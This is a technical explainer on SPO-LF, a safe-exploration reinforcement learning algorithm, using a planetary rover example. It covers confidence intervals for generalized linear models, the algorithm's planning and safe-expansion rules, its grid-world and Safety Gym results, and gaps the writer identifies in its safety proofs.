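With H in place of W, the half-width for the score is 3.5 √(φᵀH⁻¹φ) √log(2(2 + k)/δ), where k is the number of distinct feature vectors in the data. The factor 1/ξ no longer appears. Flat parts of the curve still have an indirect effect, because visits there add little to H, but they don't reduce what other visits contribute. Jun and colleagues' interval also holds with much less data. They describe it as a measure of how much information from past data transfers to a new point, which a rover needs when it assesses a distant cell.

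Later work removed the factor in other ways. Zhang and colleagues' interval has a multiplier that does not contain 1/ξ, and it also covers links other than the logistic. *Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback* (2026) keeps every set of weights that fits the data almost as well as the best set, and the formula for how much worse the fit may be does not contain the smallest slope. SPO-LF predates most of these results and uses Li and colleagues' interval, so the β values in the table are larger than a newer method would need.

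### One set of visits for reward and safety

W depends on the features of the visited states, not on the reward and safety values measured there. The agent measures both values on each visit, so both estimates use the same W. The widths of the two intervals for a state share the factor √(φᵀW⁻¹φ) and differ only in the multipliers β_r and β_g.

Suppose the reward measurements from the same 50 visits give weights of (0.2, 0.9). The flat, bright cell then has an estimated reward of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.66. The half-width is again 0.15 if the reward measurements are as noisy as the safety measurements, and 0.30 if they are twice as noisy. In both cases, another visit to bright ground narrows the reward and safety intervals by the same proportion.

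If reward and safety are estimated from the same feature vector, a rover that visits a cell to find out whether it is rewarding also learns which ground is safe. Wachi and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method based on Gaussian processes, which explored the two functions separately, first expanding the safe area and then looking for reward inside it. The shared vector has to contain everything that matters for either reward or safety, and each added feature is another direction in feature space that the visits have to cover.

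### States the agent has not seen

The interval for an unseen state has to allow for any features the state might have, so its lower end is 0. To set the upper end, the agent needs the highest estimate and the widest half-width that any feature vector could produce.

The highest estimate is μ(‖θ̃‖), because a feature vector of length at most 1 cannot give a score above the length of the weight vector. The widest half-width depends on the least-covered direction. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of W⁻¹, which is the highest value that φᵀW⁻¹φ can reach for a feature vector of length 1. It equals 1 divided by the smallest eigenvalue of W. Since the half-width contains the square root of φᵀW⁻¹φ, it can be at most β√λ. The interval for an unseen state should therefore run

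from 0 to μ(‖θ̃‖) + β√λ.

Wachi and colleagues use βλ instead of β√λ because their proof states that √(φᵀW⁻¹φ) is at most λ, when the correct limit is √λ. If λ is greater than 1, their bound is wider than necessary but harmless. If λ is below 1, as it normally is once the agent has a reasonable amount of data, λ is smaller than √λ and the bound is too low.

In the example with 25 visits of each kind, λ is 1/9. The published formula adds 0.61/9 = 0.07 to the highest estimate of 0.85, which gives an upper end of 0.92. The correct formula adds 0.61/3 = 0.20 and gives 1.05, which in practice means 1, the highest possible safety. If the rover then saw a previously unseen cell with φ = (0.7, 0.7), the interval for seen states would have an upper end of 0.84 + 0.18 = 1.02, which is higher than the 0.92 that was supposed to cover every possible feature vector.

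More data makes the problem worse because the published allowance shrinks faster than the error it should cover. After 2,500 visits of each kind, the allowance would be 0.0007, while the estimate for a cell with φ = (0.7, 0.7) would still have a standard deviation of 0.003.

The mistake does not affect which states the agent certifies as safe. The lower bound for an unseen state is 0 with either formula, so the agent never certifies an unseen state, and the interval for seen states has the square root in the right place. But SPO-LF uses the upper bounds to judge which unexplored states might be safe and rewarding, so an upper bound that is too low can make it undervalue states it has not seen.

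The correct formula also keeps the upper end for safety at or above h, with probability at least 1 − δ, because at least one state is known to be safe and an unseen state might have the same features. The published proof does not establish this, although in the example the highest estimate alone is 0.85, well above 0.3.

Wachi and colleagues repeat this step when they calculate how long the agent needs to learn the safety function to within a chosen accuracy ε. Their formula requires the smallest eigenvalue of W to reach β/ε, but with the square root restored, it has to reach (β/ε)². For an accuracy of 0.1 in the example, the eigenvalue has to reach 37 instead of 6, so the agent needs about six times as much data.

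### What the model assumes in place of smoothness

Wachi and colleagues state four assumptions:

1. Reward and safety each follow a GLM, with a known link function and unknown weights.
2. The link function is twice differentiable. Its first and second derivatives stay below the limits L and M, and its slope stays above some ξ greater than zero for all weights near the true ones.
3. The agent starts in a set of states that it knows to be safe.
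4. The measurement noise averages zero, and large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution of a given width (*sub-Gaussian* noise).

Besides the numbered conditions, the set-up assumes that the agent always moves where it intends to and observes features without error, even from a distance.

The first assumption replaces spatial smoothness, so the model does not limit how much safety can change from one cell to the next. If the camera detects the drop, the cells before and beyond the ledge have sharply different features, and their estimated safety can differ sharply too. The rover can then avoid the ledge and still drive freely on flat ground elsewhere.

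But the model does require smoothness of another kind. For any two states, it implies

|g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ L ‖θ_g‖ · ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖.

This is the Lipschitz rule with distance measured in feature space instead of on the ground. In the example, L‖θ_g‖ is 0.85, so two cells whose feature vectors differ by 0.1 can differ in safety by at most 0.085. Two cells with identical features must be equally safe, wherever they are. A Gaussian process over position does not require this and could learn that one of two similar-looking slopes is dangerous. With a GLM, a visit to the dangerous slope changes the estimate for both slopes by the same amount. The agent can tell them apart only if it has a feature that differs between them.

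## How does the agent act on these estimates, and how did it do in tests?

SPO-LF has one interval for each cell's reward and another for its safety. It plans its route using the upper ends of both intervals, as if every uncertain cell were safe and rewarding. But before each step, it checks the lower end of the next cell's safety interval and moves there only if that end is at least the threshold h.

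### One step of the algorithm

At every time step, the agent goes through the same sequence:

1. Measure the reward and safety of the current cell, and record the features of all cells in view.
2. Refit the weights and recompute the intervals. For safety, keep only the part of each interval that overlaps with all earlier ones, as SafeMDP does.
3. Form two sets of cells. The *pessimistic safe set* X⁻ holds the cells whose safety interval lies entirely at or above h, and the *optimistic safe set* X⁺ holds those whose upper end reaches h. Both sets also have to pass the checks for reachability and return.
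4. Plan the most rewarding route through the optimistic set, counting each cell at the upper end of its reward interval.
5. Take the first step of that route if it leads to a cell in the pessimistic set. Otherwise, gather information about safety first.

The safety intervals for the starting area have a lower bound of h, so those cells belong to X⁻ from the start. Unseen cells can belong only to X⁺, because their intervals have a lower bound of 0. The drawback of keeping only the overlap is that if an interval ever excludes a cell's true safety, later data cannot correct the mistake.

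The plan in the fourth step comes from a *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a cell through the values of the cells that can follow it:

J*(s) = max [ R(s′) + γ J*(s′) ]

The maximum is over the cells s′ in X⁺ that the agent can enter from s in one step, including s itself if it stays. R(s′) is the upper end of the reward interval. For an unseen cell, R is the highest reward any feature vector could produce, so the agent tends to move toward unseen cells.

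Wachi and colleagues print a rule for choosing the next move that compares cells by J* alone. This leaves out the reward of the cell the agent is about to enter, so the best cell and its neighbours score the same. The example below uses the usual rule, which compares R(s′) + γJ*(s′).

### Why the two are treated differently

Mistakes about reward have different consequences from mistakes about safety. Suppose the rover is on a cell with a known reward of 0.6, and another cell has an estimated reward of 0.5, with an interval from 0.2 to 0.8. If the rover uses the upper bound, it goes to the second cell and measures the reward. If the reward turns out to be 0.5, the rover has lost a little time and can go back. If the rover uses the lower bound instead, it never goes. If the true reward is 0.8, it misses out on 0.2 of reward at every step for the rest of the mission and may never find out.

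Unlike with reward, overestimating safety is worse than underestimating it. If the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 describes safety and h is 0.3, a rover that relies on the upper end may drive into a place it can't leave. If it relies on the lower end instead, it stays away and misses whatever reward the cell offers, but it can correct this mistake later because visits to other cells also narrow the interval.

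Optimism about reward also guarantees that, if the intervals contain the true values, the planned value J* is at least as high as the value of the best safe policy. This is because the upper ends are never below the true rewards, and the optimistic set includes every cell that is truly safe and reachable. A route that turns out to be as good as planned is therefore the best available. If it turns out worse, the agent has learned something about the rewards along it.

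The agent has to plan over the optimistic set because a plan confined to certified cells would give no value to the ground beyond them. The agent would then have no reason to find out whether that ground is safe. Planning a route through uncertified cells is harmless because the agent takes one step at a time, and each step must lead to a certified cell.

Wachi and colleagues use the term "unified exploration" for learning about reward and safety on the same visits. They contrast it with SNO-MDP, the stepwise GP method from *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020).

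### How the agent gets stuck

The agent can end up waiting forever if it plans over one set and moves within another. Suppose the map is a row of three cells, A, B and C, and the ground has the two features used earlier, flatness and brightness. Both safety weights are 0.6, both reward weights are 0.5, the threshold h is 0.3, and the multiplier β is 0.61 for both reward and safety.

A and B make up the known safe start. The rover stands on B, having visited flat, dark ground 25 times and steep, bright ground once. This gives the following values:

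| Cell | Ground | Estimated reward | Upper end for reward | Uncertainty √(φᵀW⁻¹φ) | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Steep, bright | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.00 | Yes |
| B | Flat, dark | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.20 | Yes |
| C | Flat, bright | 0.60 | 1.21 | 1.01 | No |

The upper end for C exceeds 1 because the formula does not cap it. C has the highest estimated reward and the highest upper end, so every plan leads to C. Its estimated safety is 0.72, but the lower end of the interval is 0.11, so the rover is not allowed to enter.

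The rover can instead wait on B or go to A. If it waits one step and then enters C, the total for the next two steps is 0.52 + 1.21 = 1.73. If it goes to A, it must return to B before it can enter C, so the total for the first two steps is 0.91 + 0.52 = 1.43. Waiting looks better, so the rover stays on B and plans to enter C at the next step.

At the next step, the rover has only measured flat, dark ground again, so it makes the same plan and waits again. It collects 0.40 per step when it could collect 0.60. In simulations by Wachi and colleagues, the agent often got stuck this way in a cell with a relatively small reward.

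### Event-triggered safe expansion

Their remedy is *event-triggered safe expansion* (ETSE). It starts whenever the best next cell is not certified. The agent then ignores reward for a while and plans by uncertainty alone:

J̄*(s) = max [ √(φ(s′)ᵀW⁻¹φ(s′)) + γ J̄*(s′) ]

This time the maximum is taken over certified cells only. The agent follows the plan until it reaches the cell with the highest value, then returns to planning for reward. The pseudocode line that picks each step of this trip omits the restriction to certified cells. That must be an oversight, because the formula includes the restriction and the safety theorem depends on it.

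In the example, ETSE sends the rover to A, where the uncertainty is 1.00, compared with 0.20 on B. If the new measurement leaves the estimates unchanged, the lower end for C rises from 0.11 to 0.28, which is still below 0.3. The rover returns to B, finds that it may not enter C, and goes to A again. The second measurement raises the lower end to 0.36. The rover then drives back to B and reaches C on its fifth move.

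ETSE would not have helped if A had been outside the safe start. B would then have been the only certified cell, and visiting it repeatedly would not have shown the effect of brightness. The agent needs certified cells that differ in the feature it is unsure about.

ETSE also seeks the most uncertain certified cell without checking whether a measurement there could certify anything new, a check SafeMDP makes when it looks for expanders. In a larger map, the rover might travel far to study a feature unrelated to why it can't enter C. But SPO-LF explores for safety only when safety constraints keep it from reward, so it doesn't have to map all the safe ground first.

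For this reason, Wachi and colleagues prove that the agent's policy is close to optimal at all but T* time steps, not that the agent eventually finds all safe ground, which Turchetta and colleagues proved for SafeMDP. T* is the time needed to learn the safety function to a chosen accuracy plus the number of cells in the truly safe area. The proof assumes that the visited cells vary in every feature, so it doesn't apply to a rover that can stand only on B.

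### The grid-world test

Wachi and colleagues first tested SPO-LF on the 25 by 25 grid with a 7 by 7 view. Each cell had five randomly generated features, and the weights for reward and safety were also random. The agent started with ten samples of features and safety. The threshold h was 0.1, the link was linear, and δ was 0.05 for reward and safety. They ran each method 100 times for 400 steps.

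They compared SPO-LF with an oracle that knew all rewards and safety values in advance, and with five other agents:

| Agent | Model and input | How it explores | Near-optimal policy? | Average unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO-LF | GLM, features | Reward and safety together | Yes | 0.0 |
| Step Safe GLM | GLM, features | Safety first, then reward | Yes, but later | 0.0 |
| GP (Feature) | GP, features | Safety first, then reward | Yes, but later | 0.0 |
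| GP (State) | GP, positions | Safety first, then reward | No | 0.0 |
| Unsafe GLM | GLM, features | Reward only | Yes, and sooner | 3.4 |
| Random | None | At random | No | 49.0 |

The Unsafe GLM agent learned the same model as SPO-LF but had no safety rule, so it went wherever the reward looked best. It reached a near-optimal policy sooner than SPO-LF but took an average of 3.4 unsafe actions per run. A rover that can't survive its first unsafe action would rarely have finished the mission this way.

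Wachi and colleagues also ran SPO-LF without ETSE, and it often got stuck in a cell with a suboptimal reward. So the problem in the three-cell example also occurs often on a grid of 625 cells.

The theorem about near-optimal policies can't explain SPO-LF's good result, because it applies only after T* steps, and T* was probably longer than the 400 steps of a run. T* includes the number of safe cells. Roughly one random move in eight was unsafe, which suggests that about 550 of the 625 cells were safe.

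### Features or the linear model?

SPO-LF differs from the older GP method by using features, replacing the GP with a GLM, and exploring reward and safety together. Comparisons with the other agents in the table can separate the effects of these changes.

The two GP agents differ only in their input, which is features for one and positions for the other. Only the agent that used features found a near-optimal policy. Its success was therefore due to the features, and an agent does not need a GLM to benefit from them.

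This outcome was almost certain, however, because Wachi and colleagues generated each cell's features at random, so neighbouring cells were no more alike than distant ones. A cell's position therefore carried no information about its safety, and a GP over position could not learn to predict it. The agent using that GP took no unsafe actions, probably because it rarely went far. The gap would be smaller on real terrain, where nearby ground tends to be similar.

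Joint exploration accounts for some of SPO-LF's speed. SPO-LF and Step Safe GLM used the same model and features, but SPO-LF reached a near-optimal policy sooner because it did not have to expand the safe area in directions with little reward.

The GLM's clearest benefit was faster computation. The slowest step in calculating its intervals is finding the largest eigenvalue of W⁻¹. The time this takes grows with the cube of the number of features but does not depend on the number of map cells or measurements. On a 150 by 150 grid, SPO-LF finished in a reasonable time, but the GP methods did not. Wachi and colleagues ran only five simulations for these timings and lowered the discount factor to 0.98 to reduce computing time.

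The comparison is weaker evidence about which model learns better, because the simulation calculated reward and safety as weighted sums of the features, the same form the GLM assumed. The GP had to learn this form from data. It might have done better on terrain where the features interact in their effects on reward and safety.

In a separate experiment, widening the field of view from 1 by 1 to 13 by 13 cells made SPO-LF converge faster, because the agent could certify more cells at once and plan further ahead. Wachi and colleagues treat the 1 by 1 view as a stand-in for earlier methods, which had no information about neighbouring cells, but it puts SPO-LF at a disadvantage those methods did not have. An agent that sees only its own cell never has the features of the next one, so SPO-LF's rules never let it leave the starting area, whereas SafeMDP could use a measurement to make estimates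 about the surrounding ground.

### The Safety Gym test

The second experiment used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. The simulator placed one goal and several hazards at random, and the robot had to reach the goal without entering a hazard. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and small rewards for progress towards it.

SPO-LF needs separate cells, but robots in Safety Gym move continuously, so Wachi and colleagues divided the area into a grid of 50 by 50 cells. The agent had five actions. It could move in any of the four compass directions or stay put, and another program turned each action into a series of continuous movements. The features described the closest goal and hazards, and came from a simulated lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances in 16 directions. The link function was logistic, and h was 0.7.

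Wachi and colleagues compared SPO-LF with three deep reinforcement learning methods, which store their policy in a neural network:

- *Constrained policy optimization* (CPO) improves the policy in small steps while trying to keep the expected total cost below a limit.
- *PPO-Lagrangian* and *TRPO-Lagrangian* are standard algorithms with an added penalty for cost. The penalty rises as long as the cost is above the limit.

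Every method ran 200 times, each time with a different layout. SPO-LF collected about as much reward as the others and took no unsafe action in any run. The other three made mistakes while they learned.

### What the comparison leaves out

CPO and the Lagrangian methods were not trying to avoid every unsafe step. They solve the cumulative version of the problem. OmniSafe's *Constrained Policy Optimization*, a page from the documentation of a software library, describes the guarantee of CPO as *near*-satisfaction of the limit at each update. In the worst case, the expected total cost can exceed the limit by

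√(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)².

δ limits how far the policy may change in one update (it is not a probability of failure), and ε measures how much a single step under the new policy can add to the expected cost. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the excess can be as large as 1,400 times ε, so the guarantee is of little use to a rover near a crater.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* distinguishes safe exploration from safe reinforcement learning in general by its requirement that the agent be safe during learning, not just at the end. SPO-LF met this standard in the test, while the three deep methods, which weren't designed to meet it, did not.

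SPO-LF also started with a model of where each action would lead, while the deep methods had to learn how to move. The features suited the task well, because the distance to the nearest hazard almost determines whether a place is safe. A rover's camera doesn't measure danger so directly, so someone would have to find features of soil and slope that predict it.

Before they started, all four methods received 40 samples of reward and safety from a simpler environment with one goal and one hazard. To learn that hazards are dangerous, the agent presumably needed some samples from in or very near the hazard. Collecting these in a simulation did no damage, and the count of unsafe actions began only afterwards. The designers of a real rover would have to collect such data somewhere, perhaps with an expendable vehicle.

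The safety theorem also doesn't explain why the agent had no safety violations in Safety Gym. With a logistic link, its proof needs far more than the 40 samples used there, unless the measurements are almost free of noise. The ten samples in the grid world were less of a problem because the link there was linear.

### What zero failures can show

A method that never failed in a test may still fail sometimes. If it fails in a fraction p of all runs, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the 200 Safety Gym runs, this chance stays above 5% as long as p is below about 1.5%, so the result is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 1.5%. For the 100 grid world runs, the limit is about 3%.

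The setting δ = 0.05 in the grid world allowed SPO-LF to fail in 5% of runs. If it had failed that often, the chance of 100 runs without a failure would be only 0.6%. SPO-LF was evidently safer than its settings required, as expected from its very wide intervals.

These limits hold only for environments like those in the tests. The grid world was built from the algorithm's assumptions, so it can show that the algorithm works when they are true. More runs on the same grid would narrow the statistical limit, but they would not show what happens when safety depends on something the features leave out. Safety Gym was not built to follow the GLM, which makes it a harder test in that respect, but its hazards were all of one kind that the lidar could detect.

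Wachi and colleagues describe their method as far from practical for real applications with continuous states and actions. It plans by comparing the values of all cells, and a finer grid or a robot with more joints would multiply the number of cells.

### Later work

These results date from 2021. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2023 with the same lead author, includes a successor to SPO-LF called MASE. One version of MASE keeps the feature-based intervals and no longer needs to know where each action leads, but it has only proofs and was not tested. The paper's experiments instead used a GP to judge safety and a neural network to find reward because, according to the paper, suitable features are often hard to obtain in complicated environments.

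The 2023 experiments in Safety Gym did not include SPO-LF, so they are not evidence for or against its record. The limit this time was a total cost of 20 per episode, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step. The deep methods CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian repeatedly exceeded even this limit, both during training and after their policies had settled. The test was still stricter than what CPO is designed for, because the limit applied to every episode rather than to the average.

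MASE stayed within the limit in every episode, but often only by making an emergency stop and starting again, which it did whenever it could not certify any action. It stopped in 154 of 500 episodes with a simple robot and in 397 of 500 with a simulated car. In the last 100 episodes, it still stopped 24 and 46 times, respectively. Its final policies also earned less reward than those of the deep methods. SPO-LF, from 2021, had no emergency stop and did not need one because the transitions were known and it always kept a certified way back.

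*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025) also uses an interval of this form, with a half-width of β√(xᵀΛ⁻¹x), where Λ corresponds to W. In that paper, however, x is the difference between an action's features and those of an action already known to be safe in the same state. An action that closely resembles the safe one therefore gets a narrow interval even if the agent has little data.

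*ActSafe* (2024) chooses among whole policies much as ETSE chooses among cells. From the policies it classifies as safe, it picks the one expected to pass through the states where its model is most uncertain. This uncertainty is about how the environment responds to the agent's actions, which SPO-LF treated as known.

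## What must hold for the safety guarantee to be valid?

Wachi and colleagues prove two theorems about SPO-LF, one about safety and one about reward. Unlike the algorithm's test results, which apply only to environments like those tested, the theorems cover every environment that meets their assumptions.

The safety theorem applies if the measurement noise is sub-Gaussian, the past visits cover feature space well enough, and the agent always picks its next cell from the pessimistic safe set. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

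g(sₜ) ≥ h for all t ≥ 0.

The reward theorem concerns all but T* of the steps. At those steps, with high probability, the expected total reward of the agent's policy falls short of the best safe policy's by at most

ε_V = δV_max + β_r √(2Hd log((t + H)/d)).

H, which must be greater than T*, is the number of steps over which the agent adds up reward, and V_max is the largest total it could collect. The term δV_max allows for the chance that the safety intervals are wrong, in which case the proof assumes all reward is lost. The other term adds up the uncertainty about reward along the route. With five features, σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05, no discounting, and t = H = 10,000, ε_V is about 1,050 out of a possible 10,000.

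Both the safety theorem and the reward theorem rely on the safety intervals, so both fail if those intervals are wrong. Each interval contains the true safety with probability at least 1 − δ, and the agent enters only cells whose interval starts at or above h, so a cell it enters is safe if its interval is correct. The probability bound comes from Li and colleagues, who proved it for outcomes that are independent given the features, for one feature vector at a time, and only after the data cover every direction of feature space. SPO-LF needs the bound to hold for data that the agent collects by its own choices, and for every cell the agent considers. Both theorems also assume that the GLM is the right model.

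### Data that the agent chooses itself

Suppose a patch of bright ground has a true safety of 0.5, and each measurement gives 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. If a rover always measures twice, its estimate averages 0.5 over many missions. Now suppose the rover stops after a good first reading and measures again only after a bad one. Half the time it stops at 0.6. Otherwise its two readings average 0.5 or 0.4, equally often. Its estimate now averages 0.525, which is too high even though each measurement is unbiased.

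The visits now carry information about the errors. If the rover visited only once, the error must have been +0.1. Calculating an interval as if the visits were fixed in advance means assuming that the errors still average zero once the visits are known, which is false here.

SPO-LF collects data in a similar way. When it is not allowed to enter its target cell, ETSE directs it to take more measurements until the lower end of the interval for that cell reaches h. An error that raises the lower end can therefore stop the measuring early. The resulting bias is probably small compared with SPO-LF's wide intervals, but the theorem SPO-LF borrows does not cover data collected this way. Li and colleagues themselves warn that outcomes may not be independent when earlier outcomes influence later choices, and Jun and colleagues give the same warning about their narrower interval.

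One remedy is to sort the data into buckets. The agent assigns each visit to a bucket using features and the outcomes in other buckets, but never the outcomes in the same bucket, so the outcomes within a bucket stay independent. Li and colleagues built a bandit algorithm this way. Jun and colleagues later found that its initial sampling phase broke the independence, and they changed how the algorithm fills the buckets. They also call the method a major obstacle in practice, because the agent can't pool data across buckets. This would be a serious limitation for a rover with few measurements.

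### The self-normalised bound

Li and colleagues use another remedy for their simpler algorithm. The rover picks each cell before it knows the error it will make there. Whatever has happened so far, the next error still averages zero. The running total

Zₜ = Σ ε_τ φ_τ,

where ε_τ is the error at visit τ, is therefore a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. This remains true however the rover uses its past results to choose its route.

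A *self-normalised* bound compares this total with the design matrix W from the same visits. If the smallest eigenvalue of W is at least 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every later step,

√(ZᵀW⁻¹Z) ≤ 2σ √((d/2) log(1 + 2t/d) + log(1/δ)).

The next step turns a limit on the errors into a limit on the weights. The maximum-likelihood equation makes Z equal to the sum of the differences between predicted and true outcomes, each multiplied by its feature vector. Since the slope of the link is at least ξ, a large mistake in the weights would produce a large Z. Dividing the bound by ξ therefore limits the mistake in the weights, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality carries the limit over to the score of any feature vector:

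|φᵀ(θ̃ − θ)| ≤ (2σ/ξ) √((d/2) log(1 + 2t/d) + log(1/δ)) · √(φᵀW⁻¹φ).

This has the same form as SPO-LF's interval, with a different multiplier. For five features, 400 steps and δ = 0.05, the multiplier is 7.9 in units of σ/ξ, compared with 6.1 in SPO-LF, so the repaired intervals would be about 31% wider. Li and colleagues leave the factor 2 out of the multiplier they print, which would give 4.0, but their proof includes it.

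The new multiplier grows slowly with time, reaching 10.4 after 40,000 steps. Adding features increases it more. With 50 features instead of five, it would be 17.2 at step 400.

In small problems, the repair does not widen the interval. The earlier example had two features and 50 visits, which gives a multiplier of 5.3. The interval for the flat, bright cell would run from 0.59 to 0.85 instead of 0.57 to 0.87, and it would be valid even if the rover had chosen its route based on its results. With two features, SPO-LF's interval stays wider than the repaired one until about 500 visits, but with five features, as in the grid world, it is too narrow after about 28.

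### Many cells and many steps

Each interval has some chance of being wrong, and these chances add up, so the guarantee has to cover all the intervals at once. Li and colleagues state their theorem "for any" feature vector, but their proof fixes one vector and bounds its error, which does not show that the intervals hold for all vectors at once. The safety proof by Wachi and colleagues applies this result to all cells and all times without the extra step this needs. The SafeMDP proof by Turchetta and colleagues includes such a step, which is part of the reason its βₜ is so large.

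The guarantee must account for every cell the rover considers, not only those it enters. The rover enters cells that look safe based on their intervals, and an unsafe cell can look safe only if its interval is wrong. The more cells the rover considers, the more likely such an error becomes. SPO-LF can't correct the error later because it keeps only the overlap of its intervals.

The standard fix is the *union bound*. The probability that at least one of N intervals fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, so allowing each interval to fail with probability δ/N keeps the total at or below δ. In the grid world, 625 cells over 400 steps give 250,000 safety intervals. Replacing δ with δ/250,000 raises the multiplier from 6.1 to 12.2, which only doubles the width because δ appears inside a logarithm and a square root.

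The union bound is looser than necessary here because it counts 250,000 intervals as separate chances of failure, when all of them come from the same five weights. The self-normalised bound limits the error in the five weights jointly, so it already covers every cell at every step.

| Interval | May the agent choose its data? | Holds for | Multiplier, in units of σ/ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Li and colleagues, as SPO-LF uses it | No | One cell at one step | 6.1 |
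| The same with a union bound | No | 625 cells over 400 steps | 12.2 |
| Self-normalised | Yes | Every cell at every step | 7.9 at step 400 |

For the linear link, the safety theorem is easy to repair. The agent needs a slightly larger multiplier and enough initial data to bring the smallest eigenvalue of W up to 1. The ten samples in the grid world may not have done this, since with five features, ten feature vectors of length at most 1 give a smallest eigenvalue of at most 2. Li and colleagues note that regularisation, which adds a penalty for long weight vectors, can replace the eigenvalue requirement.

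*Learning What to Recommend* (2026) corrects a mistake in a 2021 theorem by Zanette and colleagues about sums of random errors. Their bound held for each value of a parameter λ chosen in advance, but the proof used the λ that made the bound tightest, which depended on the data. The correction makes the bound hold for a range of λ values simultaneously, which replaces log(1/δ) with log(lg(√T)/δ). With T = 400 rounds and δ = 0.05, this term rises from 3.0 to about 4.5, if lg is the base-2 logarithm.

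### Covering every direction

With a logistic link, the harder problem is the coverage condition given earlier, that the smallest eigenvalue of W must be at least

512 σ²M²ξ⁻⁴ (d² + log(1/δ)).

This requirement comes from the curvature of the link. Li and colleagues first show that the estimated weights lie within a distance of 1 from the true ones. They then treat the link as a straight line near the true weights, which adds an error of up to

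32Mσ²(d + log(1/δ)) / (ξ³√λ_min) · √(φᵀW⁻¹φ),

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of W. The coverage condition makes λ_min large enough for this error to fit inside the half-width. A linear link has no such error.

The Safety Gym test used a logistic link and three features (one for the goal, one for the hazard and a constant). If the true weight vector has length 1, the smallest slope ξ is 0.105. With σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and M = 1/4 (the value Li and colleagues suggest for a logistic link), the smallest eigenvalue has to reach about 31,600. This σ is only an illustration, because Wachi and colleagues do not report the noise level.

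Each visit adds at most 1 to the sum of the eigenvalues of W, because feature vectors have a length of at most 1. With three features, the smallest eigenvalue is therefore at most a third of the number of visits, so the agent needs at least 95,000 visits. A rover that took one measurement a minute would need 66 days. The tightest possible M for a logistic link is about 0.096, which reduces the minimum to 14,000 visits. The agent in the test started with 40 samples. Even with the tightest M, that would be enough only if σ were about 0.005 or less.

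A weight vector of length 1 is also too short for most hazards. It can only produce safety values between 0.27 and 0.73, and the threshold in the test was 0.7. To take safety from 0.1 to 0.9, the score has to rise by 4.4, so the features have to change by at least 4.4/‖θ_g‖. A sharper boundary between safe and unsafe ground needs longer weights, which make ξ smaller and the demand for data much larger:

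| Length of θ_g | Smallest change in features that takes safety from 0.1 to 0.9 | Visits needed for SPO-LF's interval | Visits needed for the self-normalised interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not possible | 95,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 118 million | 5,900 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 311 billion | 430,000 |

Beyond a length of 3, each additional unit multiplies the requirement in the third column by about 50. Steep changes in safety are the reason to use a logistic link, but they also make the requirement for its guarantee very large.

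The constant feature adds to the problem. If the lidar readings run from 0 to 1, a feature vector that also contains a constant 1 can have a length of up to √3. Dividing the features by √3 to keep that length at or below 1 makes the weight vector √3 times longer. If the weight vector had length 1 before scaling, the guarantee would then require about 1.1 million visits instead of 95,000.

The last column of the table shows that the self-normalised interval needs far less coverage. Li and colleagues do not state these numbers, but they follow from the proof. The proof needs the estimated weights to be within a distance of 1 from the true ones, because ξ is the smallest slope only in that region. This holds once the smallest eigenvalue reaches

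(4σ²/ξ²) ((d/2) log(1 + 2t/d) + log(1/δ)),

which contains ξ⁻² instead of ξ⁻⁴ and does not contain M.

A valid interval can be too wide to be useful. At the minimum number of visits, the half-width in the least-covered direction can reach 0.25. With weights of length 1, no cell has a safety above 0.73, so the rover would need many more visits before it could certify any cell at h = 0.7.

### Why a cautious agent collects narrow data

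The visit counts above assume that the rover spreads its visits evenly over all directions of feature space, which it can't do if it obeys its safety rule. In the example with weights of length 1 and h = 0.7, a cell is safe only if its score is at least 0.85, so its feature vector must point almost the same way as θ_g. The part of the vector at right angles to θ_g is then at most 0.53 long. If the rover visits only safe cells, each visit adds at most 0.53² ≈ 0.28 to the two remaining directions together, and the visit count rises from 95,000 to at least 224,000.

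Seeking reward narrows the data further, because a rover that has found a good cell stays there and keeps recording the same features. It is hard to predict how slowly coverage can then grow. Li and colleagues cite an example from time-series statistics in which the smallest eigenvalue grows only like the logarithm of the number of observations. At that rate, a million observations would bring it to roughly 14.

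Their own bandit algorithm avoids this by choosing at random for the first √(dT) of T rounds, but a rover that picks cells at random may drive into the crater. The reward theorem for SPO-LF has the same difficulty, because its calculation of T* uses a result for feature vectors drawn independently from a fixed distribution. A rover that chooses its own path through neighbouring cells does not produce such data.

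Restricted data can sometimes be varied enough. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, studied an agent that never explores, such as a doctor who always gives the treatment that currently looks best. They define a condition called *covariate diversity*. Cut feature space in half through the origin, in any direction. The cases on each side must still vary in every feature, so that the smallest eigenvalue of

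E[ XXᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} ]

is at least some λ₀ > 0 for every direction u. Here X is the feature vector of a random case, and the indicator 1{…} is 1 for cases on the chosen side and 0 for the rest. If the condition holds and there are two treatments, the doctor learns about as fast as one who experiments. Without it, there is some chance that the doctor never finds the best policy.

The rover's situation is less favourable in two ways. The rover chooses which cells to visit and may keep returning to the same ones, whereas patients arrive at random. The boundary at h = 0.7 also does not pass through the origin, so the safe cells occupy less than half of feature space.

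Bastani and colleagues also propose an algorithm that starts without exploration, tests whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should, and begins to explore if they aren't. A rover could check its coverage directly, because it has the features of every cell it has visited and can calculate the smallest eigenvalue of W. But the required eigenvalue depends on ξ, and if the designers assume too low a limit on the length of the weights, the rover will leave its starting area too soon.

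### Initial data or a large safe start

Wachi and colleagues suggest two ways to meet the coverage condition. Designers can give the agent data before it starts exploring, or provide a large safe starting area and keep the agent inside it until W meets the condition.

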